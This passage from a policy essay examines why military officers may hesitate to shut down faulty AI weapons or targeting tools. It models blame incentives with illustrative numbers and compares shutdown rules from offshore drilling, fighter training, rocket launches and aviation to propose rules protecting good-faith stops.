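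Few studies of military AI have used military participants, and the recent ones do not measure blame for overriding a machine. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted AI more when it was precise, under some human control and subject to international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission, which Lushenko takes as evidence that officers do not defer to machines uncritically. In a separate experiment, 236 West Point cadets and a sample of the public tried to identify targets with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to trust a mistaken answer.

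In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prevel and colleagues, 2025), cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. The study examined their choices and feeling of control, not how others judged them.

These studies are somewhat encouraging for the colonel, because officers who know that AI makes mistakes may understand why she doubted her list. But an officer can be sceptical of a chatbot and still think badly of a colleague whose scepticism led to three deaths. Lushenko expects that if a war failed after leaders had followed a machine's recommendation, the consequences could range from censure to removal from command, but he does not say what would happen to leaders who had rejected good advice.

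Armed forces also have rules that ordinary people do not apply. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that the F/A-18 manual tells pilots to stay off the controls during a carrier catapult launch because the computer flies it more safely. A pilot who crashed after grabbing the stick would have broken that instruction, while one who crashed because the computer failed would have followed it. Kahn expects militaries to write rules assigning responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems, as they already do for ships that run aground. Where such a rule exists, it should predict a board's decision better than any survey. There may be no rule for the captain's battery, in which case the board members could rely more on their intuitions.

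Surveys of the public are probably a better guide to how legislators assign blame, since legislators answer to voters. But Awad and colleagues point out that people hear about a real accident along with emotional details, opinion columns and the views of community leaders. The pedestrians in their survey are also anonymous, while the nationality of the people killed in the *Stark* and *Vincennes* incidents probably mattered.

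Researchers could easily test this directly by giving serving officers different versions of the captain's investigation file and asking whether they would relieve him. The versions would differ only in whether he turned the battery off, whether the software was faulty and whether anyone died. Until someone does this, the car studies are the best evidence that people judge a wrongful takeover more harshly than a failure to take over, but the size of that gap is not a reliable basis for predicting what an Army board would do.

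## Why an official may leave a faulty system running

An officer who knows that others will judge his decision may, without being a coward, favour the order less likely to end his career. A small model shows how far his choice could then depart from what the Army wants. Its numbers are all invented, because nobody has measured how much blame a real officer should expect for either error, but the model still shows which quantities matter most.

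### The Army's threshold

Suppose the captain's crew has just aborted the second engagement and he cannot tell whether the software is faulty. Let p be the probability that it is, C the average loss to the Army from a needless shutdown, and H the average harm from failing to shut down a faulty system. C and H are averages because the effect of either error depends on luck. On most nights no missile arrives and an hour in standby does almost no harm, but on a rare night one arrives and eleven soldiers die. Likewise, a faulty battery may run for weeks before it misidentifies an airliner.

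If the captain shuts the battery down, the Army bears the cost C only if the software was sound, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If he leaves it on, the Army suffers H only if the software is faulty, so the expected harm is p × H. The Army should want a shutdown when the expected harm is larger than the expected cost, which happens when

p > C / (C + H)

If a needless shutdown does 10 units of harm (C) and leaving a faulty system running does 90 (H), shutting the system down is the right decision when the probability of a fault is above 0.10. Just above that threshold, almost nine in ten shutdowns would prove needless, even though each was the right decision. A needless shutdown is therefore weak evidence that an officer judged badly.

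C and H are partly value judgements, since setting them means weighing the lives of soldiers against those of airline passengers. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that doctrine, rules of engagement and law should settle such trade-offs in advance. His example is a white van that may or may not be carrying explosives. He thinks an operator under stress cannot decide consistently how much risk of each error to accept. He would have operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing and step in then, rather than rely on them to overrule individual targeting decisions. The captain has to decide whether to step in, so even if the Army followed Santoro's advice and gave him a threshold of 0.10, it would have to worry about whether he would apply it.

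### The captain's threshold

Now suppose the captain thinks only about blame. B is the blame he expects for a shutdown if nobody later proves the software was faulty. R is the total blame after a missed shutdown, and s is his share of it. The supplier and the programme manager may take some of the rest. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones, participants who had a choice of actions saw responsibility as shared between themselves, the AI system and its developer. If the software was faulty, q is the chance that someone will later prove it after a shutdown.

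The chance of vindication is p × q, because the software must be faulty and someone must prove it. In every other case the captain faces B, so his expected blame for shutting down is B × (1 − pq). If he leaves the battery on, he faces his share of R only if the software is faulty, so his expected blame is p × s × R. Shutting down is safer for him when leaving the battery on carries more expected blame. Moving every term that contains p to the same side gives

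p > B / (sR + qB)

Suppose B is 6, R is 8 and s is 0.25, so that the captain's share of the blame for a missed shutdown is 2. If a correct shutdown is certain to be vindicated, q is 1 and his threshold for shutting down the battery is a 75 per cent chance that the software is faulty. Now suppose the chance is 40 per cent. The Army expects a loss of 36 if he leaves the battery on and 6 if he shuts it down. The captain expects blame of 0.8 if he leaves it on and 3.6 if he shuts it down. He therefore leaves it on, even though he and the Army agree on the chance of a fault.

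If only half of correct shutdowns would be vindicated, the formula gives a threshold of 1.2. No probability exceeds 1, so he would leave the battery on even if he were certain that the software was faulty. Shutting it down would still carry a 50% chance of blame worth 6, or 3 on average, compared with 2 for leaving it on. With these values of B, R and s, he never shuts it down if q is below two-thirds.

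The colonel has more reason than the captain to worry about q, because his technicians can compare the radar logs with the flight records of two planes, while the captain's would have to rerun the targeting tool.

The table gives the threshold for several invented cases, with R at 8 throughout.

| Case | B | s | q | Shuts down when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy blame, proof certain | 6 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
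| Heavy blame, proof half the time | 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.2, so never |
| Heavy blame, and all the blame for a missed shutdown | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| No blame for any shutdown | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0, so at any doubt |
| Slight blame, proof likely | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

Making the captain bear all the blame for a missed shutdown helps, but his threshold is still more than four times the Army's. With B at 6 and proof certain, the Army would have to raise his own blame for a missed shutdown to 54 to lower his threshold to 0.10. The blame must be nine times B because H is nine times C. The Army may have no way to raise his blame that far. If a needless shutdown would already end his career, the Army cannot make the penalty for a missed one nine times worse without sending him to prison. Reducing B is more practical, and is the purpose of rules that protect people who stop work in good faith.

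Whether B really exceeds an officer's share of R is uncertain, though the car experiments make it plausible.

### Careers and complaints

B can be large even if no superior ever punishes a shutdown, because of what economists call career concerns. An employer cannot see talent directly and has to infer it from results, so an employee chooses partly based on what the results will suggest about him. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, argues that a manager cares about the value of his abilities to future employers while his firm cares about financial returns, and that the two may be only weakly related. Career motives can therefore help or harm the firm, depending on how closely these interests align. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some of Holmström's mathematics and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

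A battery captain's concern for his career probably helps the Army when he trains his crew, because a well-drilled battery is good for both. It is less helpful when he has to decide whether to shut the battery down. If he prevents a disaster by doing so, a promotion board may see only a period in which his battery was not ready. The board would be trying to judge his talent fairly, but from misleading evidence.

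*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2007, a working paper; published version 2009 in the *American Economic Review*) adds people who complain. Leaver models an official who regulates an electricity company and can be tough or generous with it. The official wants to make the right decision, but also to seem able to future employers and fellow professionals. The company knows its own costs, so it knows when she has made a mistake. It publicises the mistake if she was too tough and keeps quiet if she was too generous. Able officials do not mind this, since they expect to be right. Less able ones sometimes choose generosity whatever the evidence, because it hides their mistakes. If they always did so, toughness would become a sign of ability and they would want to be tough too, so they mix the two.

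For the colonel, leaving the tool on is the generous choice, like setting an electricity price slightly too high. If she suspends the tool needlessly, neighbouring staffs that rely on its target lists will protest within hours, but nobody protests while a faulty tool keeps producing lists. The comparison fails if the tool causes a disaster, because a bombed clinic is harder to hide than a slightly high price. It fits better if investigators mistake the strike for an ordinary wartime error, in which case the colonel may receive almost none of the blame.

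Leaver tested her theory on US state utility commissions. She expected officials with longer terms to worry less about their next employer and so be more willing to upset the companies they regulate. Commissions with longer terms were indeed more likely to review prices when the companies' costs were falling, which is when a review threatens the companies most. Each additional year of term was associated with savings of roughly $20 a year for the average household. This evidence comes from civilian regulators, and states with longer terms may differ in other ways, although Leaver used statistical methods to allow for that. If the result carries over to armed forces, their practice of moving commanders after a year or two could increase the pressure to avoid complaints.

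### Admitting an earlier mistake

An official who shuts down a system he chose may harm his career even if the shutdown proves justified. *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, 1989) models a manager who picks one of two projects and later learns privately that he picked the wrong one. Switching would make more money, even after the cost of switching. But it would also reveal that he had discovered his mistake late, and talented managers tend to discover such mistakes early. If the loss in future wages is larger than the gain from switching, he may continue with the wrong project.

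This theory best fits officials who backed the software, such as the programme manager who recommended it for service, or the colonel if she had persuaded her general to adopt the targeting tool. It applies less well to the captain, who did not choose his software. For an official who backed a system, shutting it down is partly an admission of misjudgement, even when the shutdown is right. In the last row of the table, the official's threshold matches the Army's. If any shutdown damaged his reputation by an extra 1, his threshold would rise from 0.10 to about 0.33, even though the Army had set B correctly.

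In the same model, this pressure is weak when the employer sees the same information as the manager, who then always changes course because doing so reveals nothing new. For a military system, superiors would need to see error reports as they arrive, without waiting for an officer to decide whether to pass them on. *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* (Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, 2009) reports experiments in which unequal information played a key role in whether people persisted. Kanodia and colleagues also expect little distortion when a manager's reputation is already settled, since one more decision will hardly change it. A colonel with a distinguished record might therefore find it easier to withdraw her own tool than a captain in his first command. They also suggest that a change would do more damage the later it came, so an official who has defended a tool for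 six months would find it harder to give up than one who has used it for a week.

An employer could remove the problem by promising to ignore whatever a change of course reveals about the manager, but it would be hard to make people believe the promise. The three economists knew of no firm that bound itself to a promotion rule covering a long history of decisions and results. An officer has the same reason to doubt Hegseth's promise that honest mistakes will no longer define a career, because the board that considers her may meet years later under another defence secretary.

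### Why full immunity goes wrong

Heavy blame for shutdowns can lead an official to leave a faulty system running, but abolishing that blame altogether would give the captain reason to stop the battery at the slightest doubt. B would then be zero, and so would the formula's threshold, as long as he bears any share of the blame for a missed shutdown.

Immunity may do the soldiers in the barracks great harm. If there were a 2 per cent chance of faulty software on each of a hundred nights, shutting the battery down every night would bring the Army an average total loss of 980, from 98 needless shutdowns at 10 each. Leaving it on every night would bring an average total loss of 180, from two missed shutdowns at 90 each. Immunity would also remove the official's reason to check. Ten minutes on the telephone to the technicians might establish that the software was sound, but he would be no better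 off for knowing.

The best argument for immunity is that missed shutdowns are so much worse than needless ones that the Army should accept too many stops. Whether this is right depends on how often doubts are justified. With these costs, stopping at every doubt is better than never stopping if more than one doubt in ten is justified. Immunity might therefore do little harm with a weapon that seldom gives its crew reason to worry. It would do much more harm with software that often produces odd but harmless results, as a targeting tool might whenever the enemy moves.

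The Army could instead keep B small but above zero. With s at 0.5 and q at 0.9, the captain's threshold matches the Army's when B is about 0.44, roughly a ninth of the blame he would bear for a missed shutdown. No general can assign blame that precisely, but B should be far smaller than the penalty for a missed shutdown, and an officer who stops a system for no good reason should still have to answer for it.

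Railways have long had penalties of this kind. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, quotes a 1933 notice on a British alarm handle that threatened a £5 penalty for improper use. London's railway byelaws still allow a fine for using an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Even with such penalties, one British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of the alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Misuse by train passengers is a poor guide to how an Army captain would behave, but it shows why those who write stop rules seldom excuse every use.

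Fear of needless stops can also go too far. Perez writes that Washington's transit authority chose not to publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because it worried that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

Immunity may not be enough to make people act, as another escalator accident shows. In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. They had little reason to fear blame for pressing it, but they could also expect almost no blame for walking past. When both penalties are zero, the formula favours neither choice. An officer with immunity who is sure the supplier will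 take all the blame for a fault would be in a similar position.

### What the model leaves out

The captain in the model cares only about blame, but most officers would be horrified to kill 160 airline passengers whether or not anyone found out. Leaver's official, by contrast, gets some satisfaction from making the right decision. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, offer a way to estimate how much conscience could matter. They model people who decide with an algorithm's help, such as a judge choosing between jail and bail. Without private penalties, their judge cares about both kinds of error exactly as much as society does and uses the same threshold as the Army, C / (C + H), so an official with those preferences would not abuse full immunity.

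The two economists then add a private penalty for making a mistake after going against the algorithm. Suppose the captain fully shares the Army's losses, but would also suffer a private loss of 20 for a needless shutdown ordered while the software's status display showed no fault. His threshold would rise from 0.10 to 0.25, a serious distortion but much smaller than the one that gave 0.75. If the display had instead warned of a fault, and he would suffer an extra loss of 100 for wrongly ignoring it, his threshold would fall to 0.05. Their paper covers recommendations from algorithms, but a technician's written warning would probably have much the same effect.

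Orders and rules also change the calculation. A high q would not protect the captain if he had defied an order to keep his launchers ready, while a rule that required standby after two false identifications should bring B close to zero. But people do not always follow such rules. Pilots must abandon a landing if their approach becomes unstable, yet Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which they did so in only about 3 per cent of cases. Fear of blame probably does not fully explain this, because the pilots are risking their own lives. They may continue because most of the unstable approaches they remember ended in a safe landing.

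Loyalty to a unit could make an officer more or less willing to shut a system down. The captain knows the soldiers in the barracks and will never meet the passengers on the airliner, so he may give more weight to C than the Army would. If the battery were more likely to shoot down helicopters from his own base, the same loyalty would make him more willing to shut it down.

An enemy who reacts causes a deeper problem, because the Army's own threshold may then change. If captains always stop their batteries after two false identifications, an enemy can try to cause two and then attack. False identifications become weaker evidence of a fault, so p should be lower after each one. C also rises, because an attack is more likely to follow the shutdown. If C rose from 10 to 60 and H stayed the same, the Army's threshold would rise from 0.10 to 0.40. Attackers already target the equipment that stops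 dangerous machines. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. According to Perez, its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. If an enemy knew that captains never stop their batteries, he could instead corrupt the software and let it go on firing at the wrong aircraft.

The model also assumes that stopping a faulty system does no harm. In July 2013 firefighters in Quebec put out a fire in the locomotive of a parked oil train and, following railway instructions, left it switched off. The locomotive had been supplying air to the brakes, which slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. Cutting power to a battery with a missile in flight could be similarly dangerous. An officer often has options between leaving a system on and shutting it down.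 The captain could change from automatic to semi-automatic mode, or call his headquarters and share the decision with a superior. Either could harm the Army less than full standby and expose him to less blame.

Fear of blame also does not explain why a system was left running if nobody had the power to stop it. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from a public database of AI failures. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. People mostly lacked clear legal authority to intervene in cases such as deepfakes and fraud, and the technical means to do so in cases involving vehicles and robots. He does not estimate how often somebody had both the authority and the means but was afraid to use them, and few of his cases are likely to be military. His findings still suggest that an inquiry into a missed shutdown should find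 out who could have given the order before it asks why nobody did.

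## Rules that protect a reasonable shutdown

Offshore drillers, fighter pilots and rocket safety officers sometimes have to stop an operation before anyone knows whether it is going wrong. Regulators and armed forces have written rules for those moments, and American aviation also protects pilots who report their own mistakes. These rules differ in who may stop an operation and in how much error they excuse.

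| Rule | Who may stop | What it protects | What it leaves out | Who may restart | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore stop-work authority | Everyone on the platform | Stopping work or declining a task | Risks short of imminent serious harm | One person with final authority | Thin |
| "Knock it off" in flight training | Anyone, in Navy training | Nothing expressly | Combat | The flight lead or whoever runs the exercise | Routine call, no public count |
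| Ending a rocket's flight | A designated safety officer | Nothing expressly, but written criteria support the officer | Most personal discretion | Nobody | Public cases, one involving a healthy rocket |
| Confidential aviation reports | Nobody, since the rule covers reports | The reporter's name, and exemption from some penalties | Accidents, crimes and deliberate breaches | Does not apply | About two million reports |

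### Stop-work authority on offshore platforms

Companies that drill for oil and gas in US federal waters must run a safety programme, which since 2013 has had to include stop-work authority. FindLaw's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?* reproduces the regulation, 30 CFR 250.1930, as it stood in January 2025. A company must give everyone on the platform the "responsibility and authority" to halt a job or turn down a task, and they must be able to do so without fearing reprisals. A contractor on his first day therefore has the same power to stop work as the drilling supervisor, and the word "responsibility" makes using it a duty.

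The power applies when there is an imminent risk, meaning anything that "could reasonably be expected to cause" death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. The rule therefore covers a worker who is wrong about the danger, as long as the fear was reasonable. Discomfort or a minor leak would not be enough.

Once someone calls a stop, everyone notified must comply immediately. The person in charge of the job must ensure it ends in an "orderly and safe manner", because a half-finished job on a well can be more dangerous than a finished one. Work resumes when the person with ultimate work authority, who has the final say on the platform, decides that there is no danger or that it has passed. The company must record that decision in writing as soon as practicable. The regulation does not require the worker who called the stop to explain it in writing, whereas Hegseth's counter-drone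 memo requires a signed explanation from the official who refuses a request.

The person who restarts work usually answers to a company that loses money while the platform is idle. Federal mining law is stricter about restarts. If a government inspector finds an imminent danger in a mine, the operator must keep people out until a government representative determines that the danger is gone (Counsel Stack, *Procedures to counteract dangerous conditions*).

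There is little evidence that offshore workers use their authority to stop work when it matters. Company policy already gave workers on the *Deepwater Horizon* that authority when its well blew out in April 2010 and killed eleven of them. The national commission on the disaster later described a survey of the crew, taken a few weeks before the blowout, in which 46 per cent thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The crew had also misread a pressure test and did not realise how much danger they were in. The 2013 regulation bans reprisals, but its text gives a dismissed worker no procedure for getting his job back.

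### "Knock it off"

Fighter pilots practise combat at close range, where a pilot who loses sight of another aircraft may be seconds from a collision. The radio call "knock it off" ends the whole exercise. Under a U.S. Air Force manual of November 2022, pilots use it when a dangerous situation is developing, the weather becomes too poor, an unexpected flight enters the area, an aircraft malfunction affects safety, or a pilot loses situational awareness, a clear picture of what is happening around her.

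That last trigger would suit the captain and the colonel well, because it lets a pilot stop when she is confused, without having to show that anything is wrong with another aircraft.

All aircraft then acknowledge the call in turn, stop manoeuvring and move to a safe altitude. They resume only after dealing with the problem and getting verbal clearance from the flight lead, the mission commander or the exercise director. Pilots can also call "terminate", which ends one engagement and leaves the rest of a large exercise running.

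The Air Force procedures do not specify who may call "knock it off", and they do not mention reprisals. A self-test in Navy Flight Manuals' *Air Combat Maneuvering*, a training text, marks "Anyone can call a knock-it-off for safety reasons" as true. In another Navy Flight Manuals training text, the formation leader repeats the call, whoever made it, and then directs what happens next. A junior pilot can therefore stop a senior one without taking command of the flight.

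Pilots may be willing to make the call because it is hardly an accusation. They also make it when they have met their training objectives, so hearing it does not imply that anyone has made a mistake. This explanation is an inference, because no public figures show how often pilots make the call or how often it proves needless. A June 2021 change to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020) separated the radio procedure for large exercises from the one for smaller flights. The change suggests that pilots use the call regularly, but not that a nervous junior pilot speaks up in time.

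The same edition covers only training. In training everyone stops together, but an enemy pilot would keep shooting.

### Ending a rocket's flight

Launch ranges can end the flight of a rocket that threatens people on the ground. *Human Systems Integration (HSI) for Safety-Critical Range Operations at Wallops Flight Facility* (Null, Daiker and colleagues, 2019) describes how NASA's range in Virginia does this. A flight safety officer watches radar and telemetry and decides whether to end the flight under rules in a flight safety plan. The rules vary by mission, so officers generally keep a printed copy in front of them.

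*Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), from the FAA, which licenses commercial launches in the US, gives guidance on writing rules for aborting those flights. The FAA considers it "critically important that flight abort rules be clearly defined in advance". Most of these rules depend on measurements, such as where the rocket would land if its engines stopped, how fast it is rotating and the pressure in its tanks. An operator may also let a safety officer end a flight that is "obviously erratic". The FAA accepts this as a precaution against unexpected problems, but not as the way to handle failures that engineers could have foreseen, because it relies too much on one person's discretion.

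The guidance covers cases where the officer cannot tell whether a machine is faulty. If all tracking data stops, the rocket may be tumbling towards a city, or a receiver may have failed while the rocket flies perfectly. A countdown begins, based on how soon the rocket could reach a place where it would cause harm. If the data has not returned when the countdown ends, the officer ends the flight. If the rocket is already above people, the officer should wait until it would normally have passed them, because an abort should never create more risk than letting the rocket continue.

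Some rules also put the burden of proof on continuing. Before a rocket crosses into an area where many more people would be at risk, its key measurements must be within a range that engineers set before launch. If they are not, the operator must end the flight.

Rocket Lab's first Electron test, in May 2017, shows how such a rule applies to a needless shutdown. Four minutes after lift-off from New Zealand, ground equipment lost contact with the rocket, which was at an altitude of 224 kilometres. A safety team from the US Army's White Sands range ended the flight. The Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017) reports that the termination system worked by shutting down the rocket's engines.

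The rocket was healthy and on course for orbit. Rocket Lab explained in a statement published by SpaceNews that a contractor had failed to switch on error correction in a device that turned radio signals into tracking data. Engineers confirmed this by replaying the raw signals from launch day through correctly configured equipment. Rocket Lab's own receivers did not have the same data loss.

Rocket Lab had hired the team that ended its flight. Its chief executive, Peter Beck, blamed "an incorrect tick box", said the decision would be tough for anyone and praised the officials' "professionalism". *White Sands Flight Safety Officials Play Role in Space Milestone* (Roberts, 2018) reports that the White Sands team supported the next launch, in January 2018. It does not name the person who sent the command, so it is unclear whether that person took part again. The published accounts mention no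 punishment.

This is the best public example of an organisation accepting a needless shutdown, but it has obvious limits. Nobody died, the flight was a test, and Rocket Lab had good reason to stay on friendly terms with safety officials before its next launch. Even so, the written procedure and the replayed data made it clear to everyone that the team had followed the rule and that someone else had caused the data loss.

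Superiors can also cite a procedure in public. After a SpaceX rocket broke up in 2015, Air Force officers sent destruct commands in case any part was still dangerous. In a statement quoted in RocketSTEM's *Behind the scenes of launch control*, the Air Force said the officers had acted "in accordance with Air Force policy and procedures".

Once rules are this exact, a computer can apply them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* describes a plan to require autonomous flight safety systems for launches by 2025. The commander at Cape Canaveral estimated that they would cut the number of range systems a launch needs from about 16 to five. Blame for a bad abort would then move from the officer at the console to the people who wrote and approved the rules. The same could happen with missile batteries, but only for faults that engineers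 can measure. Nobody can compute in advance what a correct target list should look like, the way engineers can compute a rocket's safe path from physics.

### Confidential aviation reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier and told their own airline, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. The FAA set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports.

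Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names and sends each reporter proof of receipt. Under section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations, the FAA may not use a report to punish anyone, except for information about "accidents or criminal offenses". Under FAA policy, the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if the breach was inadvertent, she has no other violation in the previous five years and she filed her report within ten days. She loses that protection if the event shows that she is not competent to fly.

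The reporting system gives nobody the power to stop a flight. A separate regulation, section 91.3, comes closer by letting a pilot deviate from any flight rule as far as an emergency requires. The pilot must explain the deviation in writing if the FAA asks.

NASA has received about two million reports through the system, so pilots evidently trust the promise or at least value the immunity. The total does not measure how many accidents the reports have prevented or how many mistakes went unreported.

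Because the aviation rule excludes accidents, a similar military rule would protect the captain's report of a needless shutdown on a quiet night, but not on the night when eleven soldiers die. An armed force that copied the aviation rule would learn a great deal about harmless shutdowns, but its officers would still fear the consequences of a harmful one.

### Just culture

Safety specialists use the term "just culture" for an approach that punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes. The British psychologist James Reason made the idea widely known in 1997. He suggested judging an unsafe act by asking, in order, whether the person intended harm, whether they were drunk or drugged, whether they knowingly broke a procedure that was available and workable, and whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same. If a colleague might well have done so, blaming the individual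 is usually pointless, because the next person in the post will probably make the same mistake.

David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, later added a category between error and recklessness, for people who drift into a risky habit because they no longer notice the risk. He recommended consoling people who err, coaching those who have drifted and punishing the reckless. European aviation law adopted a version of just culture in 2014. It protects people whose decisions fit their experience and training, but not those responsible for "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts".

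A captain who puts the battery in standby after two false identifications, tells headquarters and calls the technicians has at worst made an honest error. If he put it in standby every night so that his crew could rest, he would need coaching and closer supervision. If he saw a missile on radar and kept the launchers in standby because he did not care who it hit, he would deserve punishment. The same distinctions apply to leaving the battery on, where a captain who had never heard of the fault would be less to blame than one who had switched off the warning light because it annoyed him.

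Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and airline pilot, has objected that these categories look clearer on paper than in an inquiry. He thinks who draws the line between error and recklessness matters more than where they draw it. Outcome bias strengthens his objection, because reviewers who knew that eleven people had died could move the captain from "error" to "reckless" without noticing.

### Who may stop the system

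A rule for military AI could combine parts of all these arrangements. Other writers have proposed some of the clauses below, and the rest are inferences. No armed force appears to have tried them together.

The rule should first identify who can act: *The officer on watch may stop this system. If that officer cannot act, the deputy on the watch list may. Any operator may abort a single engagement.*

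Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming an accountable person for each engagement, and the HALO Act would name a designated commander. Both proposals tie responsibility to a use of force, whereas this clause ties it to the system, so someone is responsible even when no weapon is fired. It also gives the shutdown power to someone close to the system's operation rather than to a distant general.

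The person named to decide on a shutdown must hold a specific post on a specific shift. During launch training at Wallops, Null and colleagues saw people swap between the two senior safety posts, and the duties of each post changed with the person in it. A battery crew that did this during an attack might lose seconds working out who should decide whether to shut the system down.

The officer must also have time to decide. According to the FAA, human reaction time is usually the largest part of the delay in ending a flight, and safety officers typically take longer to react when the rocket had looked normal until the failure. The agency recommends measuring their reaction times in simulated failures, and an army could do the same with its battery crews. If the battery fires faster than a trained officer can react, engineers should build an automatic stop, because naming her as the responsible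 officer would only create a "moral crumple zone", in which she takes the blame for a failure she could not prevent.

Shared software needs a second authority who can shut it down, because a colonel who commands one brigade cannot stop a targeting tool for the others. A duty office, staffed day and night, could halt a tool everywhere when two units report the same fault. It would also give a supplier's engineer someone to warn, which the White House memorandum does not provide.

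The power to shut down a system does not give an officer command of the unit, just as a wingman who calls "knock it off" does not take command of the flight. Commanders might still object that a unit cannot have two people in charge, because a captain who turns off a battery changes his superior's plan if headquarters has routed friendly aircraft on the assumption that the battery is working. A further clause could leave the final decision with the superior: *A superior who has heard the officer's doubts may order the system kept on, by name and on the record.* The captain would then have to obey, and the superior would answer for the result. This would also avoid conflict with Article 90's ban on disobeying a lawful order.

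### Triggers set in advance

Santoro's advice to settle trade-offs in advance could become a written trigger. For the captain, the clause might read: *After two false identifications in an hour, change to semi-automatic mode and call the technicians. If they have not replied in twenty minutes, ask headquarters for cover and go to standby.* The figures are illustrations, and engineers would have to set the real ones from tests. The twenty-minute limit would work like the countdown after a rocket's tracking data stops, so if the technicians did not reply, the captain would act instead of waiting indefinitely.

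The colonel's rule for suspending the tool could depend on a sample check, since she would learn more from an hour of checking than from the length of the list. If the list doubles without new intelligence, her staff check twenty targets by hand, and she suspends the tool if they find more than an agreed number of errors. They would probably find several if the outdated map caused the increase, but should not if the list grew because of the dozens of real rocket launchers.

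Written triggers will miss some faults, so officers also need a broader ground for stopping a system, similar to the pilots' "loss of SA" (situational awareness). The clause could read: *The officer may also stop the system when she can no longer explain what it is doing.* She would have to use her judgement in applying it, and should expect to give her reasons afterwards.

After certain events, a system should have to be proven fit before it continues operating. For example, a battery might have to pass a check after every software update, and again before airliners return to the area. If it failed, it would stay out of automatic mode. Standby would then be the normal response to doubt, and people may be less likely to think an officer who keeps the battery on standby has done something drastic.

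Stopping is more dangerous in combat than in an exercise or a rocket launch. Everyone in an exercise can climb to a safe altitude, and nobody attacks a launch range because its rocket has been lost, but the captain's soldiers still need protection when he shuts the battery down. His rule should therefore copy the FAA principle that an abort must not add to the risk. Before the watch begins, his commander could decide which reduced mode the battery uses under light threat and which under heavy attack, and arrange for a neighbouring battery to cover the gap. Sometimes no cover will be available and the threat will be so severe that the battery should stay on despite its errors. The rule should then require the captain to leave it on, and protect him if he does.

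An enemy could also provoke shutdowns by deliberately creating confusing tracks. The U.S. Air Force bars anyone practising radio deception from faking a "knock it off" call, but a real enemy would ignore the ban.

Armies can't remove the danger that an enemy will provoke a shutdown, but they can make it harder by keeping the triggers secret, changing them and authenticating any stop order that arrives by radio. They can also require a second source of information when there is time. The Electron would probably have reached orbit if the safety team had been able to rely on Rocket Lab's own receivers, and a captain might check his radar against flight plans before he counts an identification as false. Switching to semi-automatic mode first limits the damage, although slowing the battery may be all the enemy wants.

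### Judging what the officer knew

A short clause could protect the officer: *Reviewers shall judge the decision on what the officer knew, or could have found out in the time available.* The legal test for neglect is already close to this standard, but it is difficult to get reviewers to apply it when they know how many people died.

Kamin and Rachlinski's results suggest that telling reviewers to ignore the outcome may not work. It would be better to hide it from them. Three battery commanders from another region could receive a file containing only what the captain had by ten o'clock, including the radar tracks and messages, and write down what they would have done. The investigator would tell them about the missile only after they had answered. News of eleven deaths would spread quickly, so the commanders might sometimes recognise the case. Mixing real files with invented ones would make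 that harder.

Officers could become careless if protection had no limits. The threshold model suggests that the blame for a needless shutdown should be small but not zero, and existing rules contain limits that would help prevent carelessness. The offshore rule requires a reasonable expectation of serious harm. The aviation scheme excludes deliberate breaches and gives immunity only to people with a clean recent record. A military rule could require the officer to call the technicians and warn dependent units as soon as she can. It would not protect officers who commit sabotage, falsify records or defy an express order.

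A battery that shuts down its AI system far more often than its neighbours in similar conditions should attract attention, though not necessarily punishment. Its captain may be careless, but his crew may also be the only one monitoring the system properly, or their copy of the software may have a real fault.

The clause would be stronger in a binding regulation than in a statement of principles. Congress could go further by adding the act of stopping a system in good faith to those that section 1034 protects from reprisal. The law would then cover the colonel's suspension of the tool as well as her message.

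### A record for leaving it on

Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend keeping records of how an AI system contributed to a decision. The record should also cover the decision to trust a system that has given a warning: *When a trigger occurs, the officer records why the system stays on or goes off, and when she will decide again.*

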